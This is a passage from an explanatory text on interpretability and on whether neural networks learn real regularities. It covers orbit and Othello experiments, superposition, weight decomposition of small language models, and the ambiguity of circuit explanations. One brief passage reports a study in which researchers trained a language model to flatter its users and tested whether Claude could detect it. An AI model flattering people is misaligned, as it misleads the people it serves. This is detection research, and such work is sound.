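The formulas for galaxies 2, 3 and 5 don't contain the distance. The cosine of a cosine always lies between 0.54 and 1, so in galaxies 2 and 5 the strongest force would be less than twice the weakest. In the simulated systems, the average distance from a planet to its sun ranged from 0.3 to 42 AU. By Newton's law, the force on the same planet would be 19,600 times as strong at 0.3 AU as at 42 AU.

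Symbolic regression returns a formula even when no good one exists, so these five formulas are better evidence that the network's force predictions follow no simple law than that the network contains five strange laws. The procedure itself works, since it recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions in every galaxy.

One could object that orbits don't reveal everything the force depends on. If a planet is too light to move its sun noticeably, its mass doesn't affect its path, so the network couldn't have learned that mass from the positions. Vafa and colleagues partly addressed this by giving the network the correct force at two points of each test orbit. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies whose masses came from the same range, so that their movements revealed both masses. The results were nearly identical. The formula was now m1 / exp(r), which at least makes the force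 weaken with distance. But it divides the force by 2.7 when the distance doubles from 1 to 2, and by about 22,000 when it doubles from 10 to 20, while the correct factor is 4 in both cases.

### Othello and a walk along a line

Vafa and colleagues ran the same kind of test on two systems with a finite number of states. In the simpler one, a walker starts at the first of five positions in a row and moves left, moves right or stays put. A network reads the moves and learns to predict the next one, which must keep the walker in the row. The other system is Othello, a game in which two players place discs on a board of 64 squares. The network reads the moves in a game, and the state is the arrangement of discs.

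For each new task, they gave every state a label of 0 or 1 at random. They trained a copy of the network on 100 examples, asked it to label other sequences, and repeated this for 100 tasks. Two measures summarise its answers:

- Respecting state (R-IB): the probability that two sequences get the same answer if they lead to the same state.
- Distinguishing state (D-IB): 1 minus the probability that two sequences get the same answer if they lead to different states.

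"Right, left" and "stay, stay" both return the walker to the first position, so the network should always give them the same answer. A network needs to do well on both measures, since one that always answers 0 respects state perfectly without distinguishing between states. Vafa and colleagues scale the results so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

They tested five architectures. In each cell below, the first number is for a network that started the new tasks from random weights, and the second is for one that had first learned to predict moves.

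| Architecture | Line, respecting | Line, distinguishing | Othello, respecting | Othello, distinguishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.35, 0.57 | 0.75, 0.80 | 0.23, 0.63 | 0.99, 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.46, 0.78 | 0.72, 0.92 | 0.44, 0.56 | 0.68, 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.27, 0.48 | 0.74, 0.68 | 0.71, 0.70 | 0.84, 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.26, 0.57 | 0.77, 0.87 | 0.30, 0.68 | 0.93, 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.24, 0.62 | 0.79, 0.86 | 0.47, 0.65 | 0.90, 0.69 |

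Learning to predict moves on the line helped all five networks respect the state and four of them distinguish states. In Othello, it made all five worse at distinguishing boards and did not help the transformer respect the state. Yet the networks' predicted moves were always legal on the line and about 90% of the time in Othello.

Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks were grouping states by which moves are legal. On the line, positions 2, 3 and 4 all allow the same three moves, so a network that only has to predict the next move can treat them alike. When they trained a network to reconstruct Othello boards, it often got the board wrong but the set of legal moves right. In both systems, all the networks were more likely to give two states the same answer if those states had the same legal moves. Grouping states this way reflects a real relation between a list of moves and what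 can come next, but a coarser one than Vafa and colleagues were looking for.

The probe shows what a network uses when it learns a new task, which may be less than its weights contain. The walker's position is always 1 plus the number of moves right minus the number of moves left, and a network that never predicts an illegal move must somehow detect when the walker reaches either end. It may track the position for that purpose and still not use it in a new task. Other researchers have used simple predictors, also called probes, to read the Othello board from a network's activations, although such readings raise other doubts.

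The results still matter to anyone who wants to reuse a network. Vafa and colleagues trained the Othello networks on three further questions about the board, such as which player had more discs. The networks that had done better on the two measures also tended to do better on these questions.

### The same orbits with a different network

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, investigated why the orbit network had failed. They first attributed the failure to the 7,000 bins. Each bin begins training with its own random list of numbers, so the network starts with no information about which bins are close together and has to learn this from the data.

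Liu and colleagues searched the weights that Vafa's group had released for directions that corresponded to position. The best direction for each coordinate had an R² of about 0.86. If every bin counts equally, this leaves a typical error of about 11 AU, twice Jupiter's distance from the Sun. When they plotted a circular orbit using these directions, it broke up into four fuzzy clouds. A network that doesn't represent a planet's distance from its sun is unlikely to learn a law that depends on that distance. Liu and colleagues accept that the network might store positions in a more complicated way, and its accurate predictions give some reason to suspect that it does.

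To see what would help, they trained small networks on simple waves and varied the number of bins, V, and the amount of data, D. The error in the learned map followed a rule:

1 - R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

Doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. Networks with fewer bins learned much better maps, but bins that are too wide make predictions less precise.

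They then dropped the bins and gave the network ordinary coordinates, which Vafa's group had found worked less well than bins. Liu and colleagues traced the difficulty to small errors that build up as the network predicts one position from another, until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies away. Adding random noise to the past positions during training made the network much more robust. With the right amount of noise, ordinary coordinates gave better predictions than bins at every data set size they tried.

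Even then, the network did not learn Newton's account until the researchers changed how much of the past it could use. They compared networks given the last 100 positions with networks given only two, using linear probes to read two sets of quantities from the activations. One set was the force on the planet and the force's two components. The other described the ellipse, including its length, width and orientation.

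| Past positions available | R² for force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the first network works like Kepler, fitting an ellipse to the past positions and continuing along it, and that the second works like Newton. In their data, a planet at a distance of 1 takes about 31 time steps to complete an orbit, and the slowest planet takes about 89. A record of 100 positions therefore always covers at least one full orbit, so the whole ellipse is available to fit.

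Two positions show only a short piece of the orbit, but they are enough if one knows the force. With a time step of Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position - previous position + acceleration × Δt²

Suppose a planet moves in a circle of radius 1 around a sun that pulls it with an acceleration of 1, and Δt is 0.2. Its current position is (1, 0) and its previous position was (0.9801, -0.1987). Without the acceleration, the formula gives (1.0199, 0.1987), where the planet would be if it continued in a straight line. The acceleration points towards the sun and subtracts 0.04 from the first coordinate, which gives (0.9799, 0.1987). The true next position is (0.9801, 0.1987).

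### What the probe would find anyway

A high R² for force may not mean that training taught the network about force. Liu and colleagues gave every orbit the same sun, at the same place and with the same mass. The pull on a planet, per unit of its mass, is then fixed by its current position alone:

F_x = -x / r³ and F_y = -y / r³, with r² = x² + y²

The current position is one of the network's inputs, so a layer with many nonlinear units produces many different functions of x and y. A probe may be able to combine these into something close to F_x even if the weights are random. Testing this would require running the same probe on an untrained network of the same size and on the bare coordinates. If the untrained network also reached 0.999, the trained network's score would not be evidence that it learned F_x from training.

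The network with 100 past positions already gives a partial baseline. It also receives the current position, but its R² for force is only about 0.9, so force isn't equally easy to read from every network that has the position. Similarly, a network can have enough information to work out the ellipse without making it equally easy to read. Two positions are enough to estimate a planet's speed v, and with this sun the ellipse's half-length a follows from 1/a = 2/r - v², where r is the planet's distance from the sun. Yet a probe recovers the ellipse's measurements from the two-position network with an R² of only about 0.9.

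A probe thus seems able to reach an R² of 0.9 even for a quantity the network has no particular use for, which makes the differences in the results more impressive than they look. The unexplained share of the variation falls from about 10% to 0.1% for force, and from about 10% to 0.2% for the ellipse. These drops are fairly good evidence that the two networks compute different things. Stronger evidence would come from changing the activations that correspond to force and checking whether the predicted position moves as Newton's formula requires.

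Calling the network "Newtonian" also overstates what it can have learned. Its data contained only one sun, so it could not learn how force depends on mass. In the simulations by Vafa's group, some suns were ten times as heavy as others, so a network would need at least three of a planet's positions to infer the sun's mass. Two positions show the planet's velocity but not how quickly the velocity is changing. The two groups' tests also differed, so a network could pass one and fail the other. Liu and colleagues looked for force in the activations, while Vafa's group checked whether a network used the state when it learned a new task.

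### Which relations

Liu and colleagues describe the network with the longer memory as fitting curves, "effectively memorizing the training distribution". That seems an unfair description of fitting ellipses, as Kepler did. One hundred positions consist of 200 numbers, but if the sun's position is known, an ellipse reduces them to four: its size, elongation and orientation, and the planet's starting point. Random labels can't be reduced this way. Kepler's ellipses also hold for planets he never observed, so they are a relation in the world as well as in his data.

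Newton's law applies more widely than a fitted ellipse because it explains why the orbits are ellipses and when they will stop being ellipses. Suppose a passing star knocks a planet off course halfway through the record. An ellipse fitted to all 100 positions would mix up the old orbit and the new one, while a rule that uses the last two positions would be right again within two steps after the star left. Liu and colleagues speculate that only networks that have learned the mechanism will predict accurately in situations very unlike their training data. But their own two-position network would probably fail in a system with two suns, because it has learned only the pull of a single sun in a fixed position.

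The orbit experiments also help evaluate the no-miracles argument. The network that Vafa's group trained predicted orbits in solar systems it had never seen, and not by luck. It therefore matched "the structure of the target" if that means capturing some regularity in how planets move. But it appears not to have captured the law of gravity. If matching requires that, the network succeeded without a match, and the argument depends on such cases being rare. The argument is much easier to defend with the weaker meaning, but then we can't conclude from it which regularity the network has captured.

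Freeborn (2026) reaches a similar position from philosophy in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*. He holds that a system understands a property of its target if it contains an adequate internal model that tracks real regularities, has stable links to the target and supports reliable prediction. He thinks deep networks often meet this standard but fall short of scientific understanding, partly because what they learn is "only weakly unifying". A network whose predicted forces follow a different formula in every galaxy is an extreme example of weak unification.

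Choosing the more accurate network would not have led anyone to Newton's law here. The network given 100 past positions made smaller errors than the one given two, because a long record averages out noise, but it used ellipses instead of Newton's law. Liu and colleagues tried two positions because they already knew that Newton's law requires no more. They call this a simple and general assumption, and it is much weaker than building Newton's laws of motion into the network, as Lemos and colleagues did. It is still knowledge about the target, of the kind that Kieval wants designers to put into an architecture. Scientists who don't yet know the law they are looking for may not know how many past positions it requires.

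## How far the parameters of a language model can be read

Nanda and colleagues could look in the modular-addition network for traces of a rule they already knew. A language model has to continue almost any text, so researchers have no single rule to look for and must first divide the network into parts they can study separately.

### Why a neuron is a poor unit

The obvious parts of a network to study are its neurons, the units whose values make up a layer's activations. Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, write that early researchers tried to study neurons one by one and found it infeasible. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, in which a layer encodes more features than it has neurons.

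Two neurons can encode three features if each feature has its own direction. Suppose the directions are 120 degrees apart:

cat = (1, 0), car = (-0.5, 0.866), cake = (-0.5, -0.866)

The next layer computes a value for each feature by multiplying the two activations by that feature's two numbers and adding the results. If the input contains only a cat, this gives 1 for "cat" and -0.5 for each of the others, and ReLU turns the negative values into zeros. A cat and a car together produce the activations (0.5, 0.866), which give 0.5 for "cat", 0.5 for "car" and -1 for "cake". The result still shows which two are present, but each has half its usual value. If all three are present, their activations cancel out and the layer detects none of them. Superposition therefore works best for features that rarely occur together, as is the case for most of the things people write about.

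The first neuron has the value 1 for a cat and -0.5 for a car or a cake, so it has no simple meaning. Any weight attached to it affects all three features. This is one reason Boge and Kieval could find no meaning in single weights. The encoding is still regular, and anyone who knows the three directions can read it.

### Studying activations or weights

Most researchers who study language models look for such directions in the activations. They often use a transcoder, a second network trained to imitate one layer of the model. A transcoder has many more units than the layer but can use only a few at a time, which makes each unit more likely to respond to a single feature.

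Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, credit these methods with significant advances but point out that a transcoder computes its outputs differently from the layer it imitates. Someone who understands the transcoder still can't easily tell which of the original weights produce the layer's output. Transcoders are also prone to feature splitting, in which a larger transcoder replaces one broad unit with several narrow ones. In the extreme, a transcoder could become a lookup table with a separate unit for every training example.

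Bushnaq and colleagues instead decompose the weights. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition, divides a network into pieces made of weights, so any selection of pieces is a network with the original architecture.

### Taking a weight matrix apart

Each piece is a rank-one matrix. It measures how far the activations point in one direction, v, and writes the result along another direction, u. If v is (1, 1) and u is (0, 2), for example, the piece adds its two inputs and writes twice the total to the second output. Bushnaq and colleagues write each weight matrix W as

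W = u_1 v_1^T + u_2 v_2^T + ... + Δ

where each product u v^T is one piece and Δ is whatever the pieces leave over. They allow more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, because superposition may require them. One can split any matrix this way in endlessly many ways, most of them useless, so they train the pieces to meet four requirements:

- **Faithful to the parameters:** the pieces add up to the original weights. Including Δ guarantees this, and training keeps Δ small.
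- **Minimal:** as few pieces as possible matter for any one input.
- **Mechanistically faithful:** the pieces that matter are enough to produce the output, whatever one does to the others.
- **Simple:** each piece does as little as possible.

A second network, trained to find out which pieces matter, gives every piece an importance g between 0 and 1 for each token of a text. An importance of 0 means that removing all or part of the piece at that token doesn't change the output. Training pushes these values down so that the account uses as few pieces as possible.

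They then test the importances by weakening pieces. Each piece is multiplied by

m = g + (1 - g) × r

where r can be anything from 0 to 1. A piece with an importance of 1 always keeps its full strength, while a piece with an importance of 0 can have any strength. The output should stay the same for every choice of r.

This test is much stricter than removing all the unimportant pieces at once. Suppose one piece raises the score of the word "her" by 5 and another lowers it by 5. Removing both changes nothing, so the laxer test could count both as unimportant. Removing only one changes the score by 5, so under the stricter test both are important. The stricter test also rules out cheating by inventing a separate piece for every training example and marking it as important only for that example. Such pieces would give the right outputs on their own, but they would ruin one another's outputs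 when partly switched on.

It is impossible to try every combination of strengths, so earlier versions of the method tried random ones. Bushnaq and colleagues also search for the most damaging combination by repeatedly adjusting the values of r in whatever direction changes the output most. The word "adversarial" refers to this search.

A rank-one piece is fairly simple, but it can still do two unrelated jobs, one when the activations point along v and another when they point the opposite way. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore add a penalty for pieces that matter often, which makes training more likely to separate such jobs.

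### What two hundred pieces account for

They applied the method to a four-layer transformer with 67 million weights, which they had trained on part of the Pile, a large collection of text and code. They left out the tables that convert tokens to activations and back, and took apart the other 24 matrices, which contain about 28 million weights. Training used 9,972 of the 38,912 pieces available. On average, 205 of these 9,972 (about 2%) matter for any one token.

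The full list of pieces is not usefully shorter than the weights. Each piece has either 1,536 or 3,840 numbers, so the whole list takes between 15 and 38 million numbers. A reader can ignore 98% of the pieces when studying a particular token. But the network that decides which pieces to ignore has more than 400 million weights, going by the dimensions Bushnaq and colleagues give, and nobody has explained how it works. Researchers can't make the same decisions by hand, though they can check them by ablation.

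The table shows how well the decomposed network predicts the next token, measured by the same loss as for the modular-addition network. The last column gives the point in training at which the original network predicted equally well.

| Pieces in use | Loss | Share of the original's training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, without Δ | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important pieces, with the rest at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
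| Only pieces with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

A loss of 2.71 corresponds to a typical probability of 6.7% for the correct token, and a loss of 2.94 to 5.3%. Closing this gap takes most of the training, because networks learn the easiest patterns first and improve more slowly afterwards. Measured by the amount of training, the important pieces account for what the network had learned in roughly the first tenth. Bushnaq and colleagues know of only one other method with a published figure of this kind, an activation-based method that scored 10% when it replaced a single layer of GPT-4. They warn that such comparisons are rough.

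The decomposition does worse when the search for damaging combinations runs longer. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the damage as a KL divergence, which is 0 when two networks give the same probabilities. After 20 steps it was 0.83, as if the original network gave a token a 100% chance and the altered one gave it 44%. After 160 steps it was 25, which would make the altered network's chance about 1 in 90 billion. So some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces completely change the output, and the third requirement holds only loosely. The researchers don't think perfect robustness is the right goal, because a long enough search can add up small, harmless effects from many unused pieces. But they can't yet say how much robustness is enough.

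They also tested whether each piece responds to a recognisable kind of text. They gave a language model several passages for which a piece matters and one "intruder" for which it doesn't, and asked the model to find the intruder. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. Once they ignored importances below 0.1, the pieces scored about as well as the units of ordinary transcoders, and better than those of transcoders trained to reproduce the network's final output. Making eight times as many pieces available hardly changed how many the method used, so the method seems to avoid feature splitting. However, a good intruder score shows only that the passages have something in common, not what the piece does with it.

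### "It is", a princess and an unclosed bracket

Some pairs of pieces capture recognisable relations in English. In the second layer's attention, one piece responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", and another responds to the word "it". When both are active, the network moves information from "it" to the verb, which helps distinguish "it is" from "she is". However, the pair often connects a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

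Bushnaq and colleagues followed longer chains of pieces for a few short prompts. After "The princess lost", the network gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They looked for the smallest set of pieces that would keep this prediction even when a search weakened the others, and found a set of 150. One path through these pieces carries the information that a princess is female to the position of "lost". Another path detects the verb and makes a pronoun more likely. Removing one piece from the first path changes the network's top prediction to "his".

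Without the adversarial search, Bushnaq and colleagues found a set of only six pieces that gives "her" a probability of 0.895. When a search varied the strengths of the other pieces, the probability fell below 0.0005. The six pieces can produce the answer, but they leave out most of what the network does to suppress other answers. The researchers suspect that many published accounts of circuits have the same fault. Even their set of 150 pieces is incomplete, since the search lowers the probability of "her" to 0.443.

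The prompt "The prince lost" gave a similar result for "his", with 95 of the same pieces. Without the search, six pieces were again enough to produce the answer. Running the *princess* prompt with only those six pieces also gave "his", which suggests that the network predicts a male pronoun by default. If so, the weights reflect a fact about the text in the Pile rather than about princes.

The bracket example uses the prompt "< u , v", after which the network gives ">" a probability of 0.547. Removing two pieces from the later layers reduces this to 0.046, and the network predicts other closing symbols instead, such as ")". It still has the information that something is open, but no longer has the information about which kind of bracket it was. The set for this prediction contains 158 pieces, and the network gets the information about the opening bracket through attention in more than one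 layer. Removing the contribution of the second layer's attention lowers the probability of ">" to 0.015.

These accounts trace where information goes, but not exactly what happens to it on the way. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that no one could compute the network's output from their diagrams, because each arrow reduces a nonlinear interaction to a single number. Yip and colleagues found a similar gap in the account of the modular-addition network, but closed much of it with a formula. No one has done that for a language model, and Bushnaq and colleagues have examined only a handful of their model's behaviours.

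### Editing single pieces

If a piece does what its description claims, changing it should have a predictable effect. Bushnaq and colleagues picked a piece that matters when the network is about to complete an emoticon such as ":)" and changed its output direction to favour the letter "o". The network then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces. They compared this edit with LoRA, a common method of adjusting a network with a small amount of extra training. LoRA with 947 examples did better than the hand edit. With 10 examples, it disturbed the network's output less than the hand edit did on nearby text, but more on the rest of the data. They call their example cherry-picked because they chose a task with only a few pieces devoted to it.

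Christensen and Smith had edited facts in a larger network with an earlier version of the method, which used only random ablations. They first tested it on a toy transformer that has to find an earlier copy of a special token and repeat whatever came after it. The method recovered the expected two steps. They then applied it to GPT-2-small, the smallest version of a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, using two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". Suppressing one piece in the first layer made "golf" much less likely after the second sentence. But when they asked for the most famous athlete in golf, the network still produced "Tiger Woods". The weights seem to hold the relation between the golfer and his sport separately in each direction, whereas a person who knows the fact could state it either way round.

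Two sentences use only a small part of what a network can do. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, argue that pieces found this way can therefore have unpredictable effects on other text. Their targeted method also trains on ordinary text, and one large leftover component handles everything the chosen inputs don't use. They applied it to CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages, in the network that Bushnaq and colleagues had studied. The method found 1,638 pieces with about 7% of the computing the full decomposition took. A network made of only these pieces predicted CSS fairly well but failed on English and every other language they tried.

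Vigouroux and Sharkey also edited a 12-layer network. To use numpy and pandas, two collections of ready-made code, Python programmers nearly always write "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd". They found pieces of the network specific to each line, swapped the output directions of two pairs and rescaled them. The network then completed "numpy as" with "pd" and "pandas as" with "np", while its predictions for most other text hardly changed. This is better evidence than the ablations, because the method doesn't train pieces to be swappable and the swap could easily have failed. It shows that particular pieces hold this relation and that the network uses them. Duede could fairly say the chemistry example didn't show this. But Vigouroux and Sharkey acknowledge that short memorised phrases are easy cases.

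The 12-layer network has 85 million weights outside its embedding, and the researchers describe it as "tiny by frontier-model standards". GPT-3 is about 2,000 times larger, and some openly available models from 2025 have around a trillion weights. OpenAI and Anthropic don't usually publish the sizes of their leading models. The largest language model that anyone has fully decomposed with this method is still the one with 28 million weights in its matrices. GPT-3 is about 6,000 times larger than that model.

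### Training networks to be easier to read

Another approach is to make the weights simpler from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code while forcing nearly all the weights to be zero. In the sparsest networks, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron then connects to only a few others, which discourages the network from spreading a feature over many neurons.

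In one task, the model had to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Gao and colleagues traced its ability to do this to a few parts. One neuron detects quotation marks, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type. Across their tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks with a similar loss.

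These networks take a hundred to a thousand times as much computing as ordinary ones of similar ability, so companies are unlikely to replace their products with them. They show that a network can learn some relations in a form people can read neuron by neuron, but not that an ordinary network learns the same relations in the same way.

### Giving the weights to a language model

A language model might be able to read weights that people can't. In 2026, Takehi and colleagues at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, could describe what several small networks did from their weights, given as rows of numbers. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) tested whether this ability comes from reading the weights or from recognising familiar data sets. He gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of image networks, about 125,000 per network,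 and no tools for running code.

One network had been trained on CIFAR-10, the set of photographs that Zhang and colleagues had labelled at random. Claude named the data set and used the signs of the final weights to correctly separate the outputs for vehicles from those for animals. Ahmed then changed the order of the outputs, which did not affect the network's accuracy. Claude found the two groups in their new positions but named the classes as if they were still in the usual order, so it labelled the outputs for cars and lorries as deer and horses. It interpreted nine pairs and got all of them wrong.

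Another network classified satellite images with 99.57% accuracy. Claude correctly identified that a green feature favoured the output for trees, but it named that output "frog" and described the data as photographs of animals. In both cases, Claude found a real relation in the weights but interpreted it using a familiar data set. Ahmed ran most of the tests only once, and he notes that tracing so many weights without a calculator may be impossible for any reader.

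Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, ran more repetitions and got similarly mixed results. Claude was given the middle layers of three small language models and a way to run code. In all 15 attempts, it identified an attention head that copies earlier text. But when asked what language the models had learned, it answered "English" all 15 times, although one had learned Python and another Japanese in Roman letters. Claude did better when asked which of two larger models Kundu had trained to flatter its users, answering correctly in all six attempts. For that test it also had the vocabulary and the embedding, which connect the weights to words.

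Size affects how well a language model can read a network, even among networks far smaller than these. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) cites a finding by Liu and Yang that GPT-6 Astra reliably read networks of 353 weights without tools but did worse at 3,457. Specialised training may help. *Computation, not weight access* (2026) describes Weight Oracles, a language model with 3 billion weights that researchers trained to diagnose small transformers from their weights, with ordinary code doing some of the calculation.

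A successful edit is limited evidence that the editor can read a model's parameters. Kundu let Claude modify Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model that often repeated itself until it ran out of space. The model's score on a set of mathematics problems rose from 6.7% to 58.1%. All of Claude's edits were to the model's last step. They made the choice of tokens more random and changed how readily the model wrote "Wait" or stopped reasoning. The added randomness alone raised the score to about 21%. Claude could fix the repetition this way without learning how the model uses its weights to solve mathematics problems.

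## Whether a network has one correct interpretation

When Claude named the output for trees "frog", it had found a real pattern in the weights but supplied the meaning itself. A sceptic can say that every interpretation of a network is like this, and that the structure comes from the interpreter. People in Britain see a plough in seven of the northern stars and Americans see a ladle, but people learn nothing about the stars from either picture.

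In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam made a similar but more extreme objection. He argued that any ordinary object, even a rock, carries out every computation with a finite number of states, if we can freely choose which of the object's states stand for which of the computation's. If he is right and nothing restricts this choice, we learn nothing about a network from being told that it runs a certain algorithm.

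### A second network for the staircase light

The earlier network for the staircase light counts the switches that are up and subtracts two if both are. Here is another network for the same light:

y = ReLU(x1 - x2) + ReLU(x2 - x1)

One unit is positive only when x1 is larger, and the other only when x2 is larger, so y is the absolute difference between the inputs. In the last row of the table, both networks receive an input that no real switch can produce.

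| x1 | x2 | Counting network | Comparing network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

When both switches are half-raised, the counting network returns 1 because they add up to 1, while the comparing network returns 0 because they don't differ. "Exactly one is on" and "the two differ" both correctly describe the four real cases, and no further data about the light could favour one over the other. But anyone who has the weights can tell which rule a given network follows.

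Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same death. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five predictors out of 30, and he pointed out that many of the resulting regressions usually fit almost as well as the best one. When he trained a neural network 100 times on simple data from different random starting weights, it reached 32 distinct solutions with about the same error on new cases. If one version of Deep Patient relied on medication and another on blood tests, and both predicted equally well, their success would not show which has more to do with the disease.

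People can also change a network's weights without changing its function. They can swap two hidden units, as long as they move each unit's weights with it. A layer of 512 units, like the one in Nanda and colleagues' network, has more than 10^1166 possible orders. They can also rescale a ReLU unit, because multiplying its input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. In the counting network, one can multiply everything going into h2 by 10 and divide the weight coming out of it by 10:

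h2 = ReLU(10*x1 + 10*x2 - 10)

y = h1 - 0.2*h2

This returns the same output as before for every input, including half-raised switches. The change is like measuring a spring in millimetres instead of centimetres. It is harmless unless someone interprets a weight by its size alone, since the weight that was -2 is now -0.2 and has the same effect.

The sceptic's objection is more serious when applied to a single network with fixed weights. If several incompatible algorithms describe that network equally well, nobody can claim to have found the one algorithm it runs.

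### Clocks and pizzas

In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained two transformers to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention and learned the clock method that Nanda and colleagues had found, which multiplies sines and cosines. The other had its attention fixed to give the two numbers equal weight, and it learned a different method, called the pizza.

Both methods place the numbers on a circle, but the pizza method, like the network that Yip and colleagues studied, uses the point halfway between the two numbers. On a clock face, the midpoints of 1 and 3 and of 12 and 4 lie towards 2 from the centre, while the midpoint of 7 and 9 lies in the opposite direction, towards 8. All three pairs add up to 4 modulo 12, and their midpoints lie on one line through the centre. The network therefore only has to find the line closest to the midpoint, and the regions around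 these lines look like slices of pizza. It has to treat the two ends of a line alike, which it can do by taking an absolute value. ReLU units can easily compute absolute values, as they do in the comparing network for the staircase light.

The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 5 and 11 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 4 and 10, although the first pair adds up to 4 and the second to 2. This weakness appears as an extra factor in the score for each possible answer c:

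clock score = cos(w(a+b-c))

pizza score = |cos(w(a-b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b-c))

On the clock face, the factor is 0.87 for 1 and 3, 0.5 for 12 and 4, and 0 for 5 and 11. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite. The network also adds up the scores from several circles, so a large factor on one circle can compensate for a small factor on another.

Because of the extra factor, a pizza network's score for the correct answer depends on how far apart the two inputs are. Zhong and colleagues measured this on a scale from 0, where the distance determines the score completely, to 1, where it makes no difference. The value was 0.17 for the network with fixed attention and 0.85 for the one with ordinary attention. They also kept only one of the circles in the fixed-attention network and compared the resulting scores with both formulas. The pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation and the clock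 formula for 75%.

The researchers then trained many networks with attention somewhere between fixed and ordinary. As attention became more ordinary, the networks switched quite abruptly from pizzas to clocks. Many used neither method. Only 34% of the successful one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles, and the researchers left most of the other methods for later study.

So researchers can't work out a network's algorithm from its training data and its accuracy, even when the accuracy is perfect. But these experiments are also evidence against the sceptic's claim that researchers always supply the structure themselves. Zhong and colleagues knew about the clock method and tested for it, and one of their networks failed the tests. If the sceptic were right, they should have found a clock in that network too.

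### Forty-five thousand explanations of one network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether a fixed network has only one explanation that meets the field's usual standards. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute the exclusive-or function. The network was small enough for them to search very thoroughly for certain kinds of explanation.

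The researchers first found 85 circuits, meaning parts of the network that give the right answers on their own. They then interpreted the units in each circuit as logic gates, such as "at least one input is on", and required each unit's interpretation to follow from those of the units that feed it. Each circuit had 536 consistent interpretations on average, for a total of about 45,500.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for units that behave like its intermediate steps. They tried only two algorithms and found perfect matches for both, 159 in total.

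Larger networks had more explanations. When Méloux and colleagues increased the number of units per hidden layer from two to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first approach and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. No network had exactly one explanation by the first approach, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match by the second. Networks that computed several gates at once had fewer explanations, perhaps because they had fewer spare units. A larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s also had many explanations, with 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

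In the counting network, the unit h1 is the number of switches that are up, which can be 0, 1 or 2. If every unit has to stand for a yes or a no, h1 could mean "at least one is up" or "both are up". Only the first reading works in this network, because h2 already means "both are up", and under the second reading no unit would distinguish one raised switch from none. A network with more units may allow both readings. The ambiguity comes from requiring a yes or a no, and reading h1 as a count removes it.

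Redundant parts are another cause. Suppose an engineer puts the counting network and the comparing network side by side, averages their outputs, and treats any average above 0.25 as meaning the lamp is lit. Either half then gives the right answer without the other, so the network contains two perfect circuits that use different algorithms. The correct explanation is that the network does both. Reporting only one half relies on too weak a test, since showing that a part *can* produce the answer alone doesn't show that the rest does nothing. The six pieces that Bushnaq and colleagues found for "The princess lost" had the same problem.

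Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even when they propose the same algorithm and only place it in different units, so the 45,500 explanations are not 45,500 different algorithms. But the researchers did find perfect matches for two different algorithms in one network. They doubt that preferring simple explanations would solve the problem, and suggest it would be odd to reject a completely different explanation only because it needs one more unit.

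### When the translation does the computing

In the second approach, Méloux and colleagues used a standard from causal abstraction, a theory of when an algorithm correctly describes a network. To apply it, researchers run the network on one input, replace some of its activations with those from another input, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. In the counting network, for example, inserting h2 from a run with both switches up into a run with only the first up gives -1. The algorithm gives the same result if it subtracts two from a count of one.

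A large network may spread one variable over many units. Researchers therefore transform the activations into new coordinates, make the replacement there and transform them back. They usually allow only linear transformations, such as rotations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without such a limit, and under a few assumptions, every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves it, so the standard cannot show which algorithm a network uses.

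The main assumption is that two different inputs never produce the same activations in any layer. A complicated enough translation can then identify the input from its activations, compute what the algorithm would do next, and select activations that make the network give that answer. The last step requires another assumption, that for each possible output there are some activations that produce it. The algorithm is then in the translation, so the network could be almost anything, like Putnam's rock.

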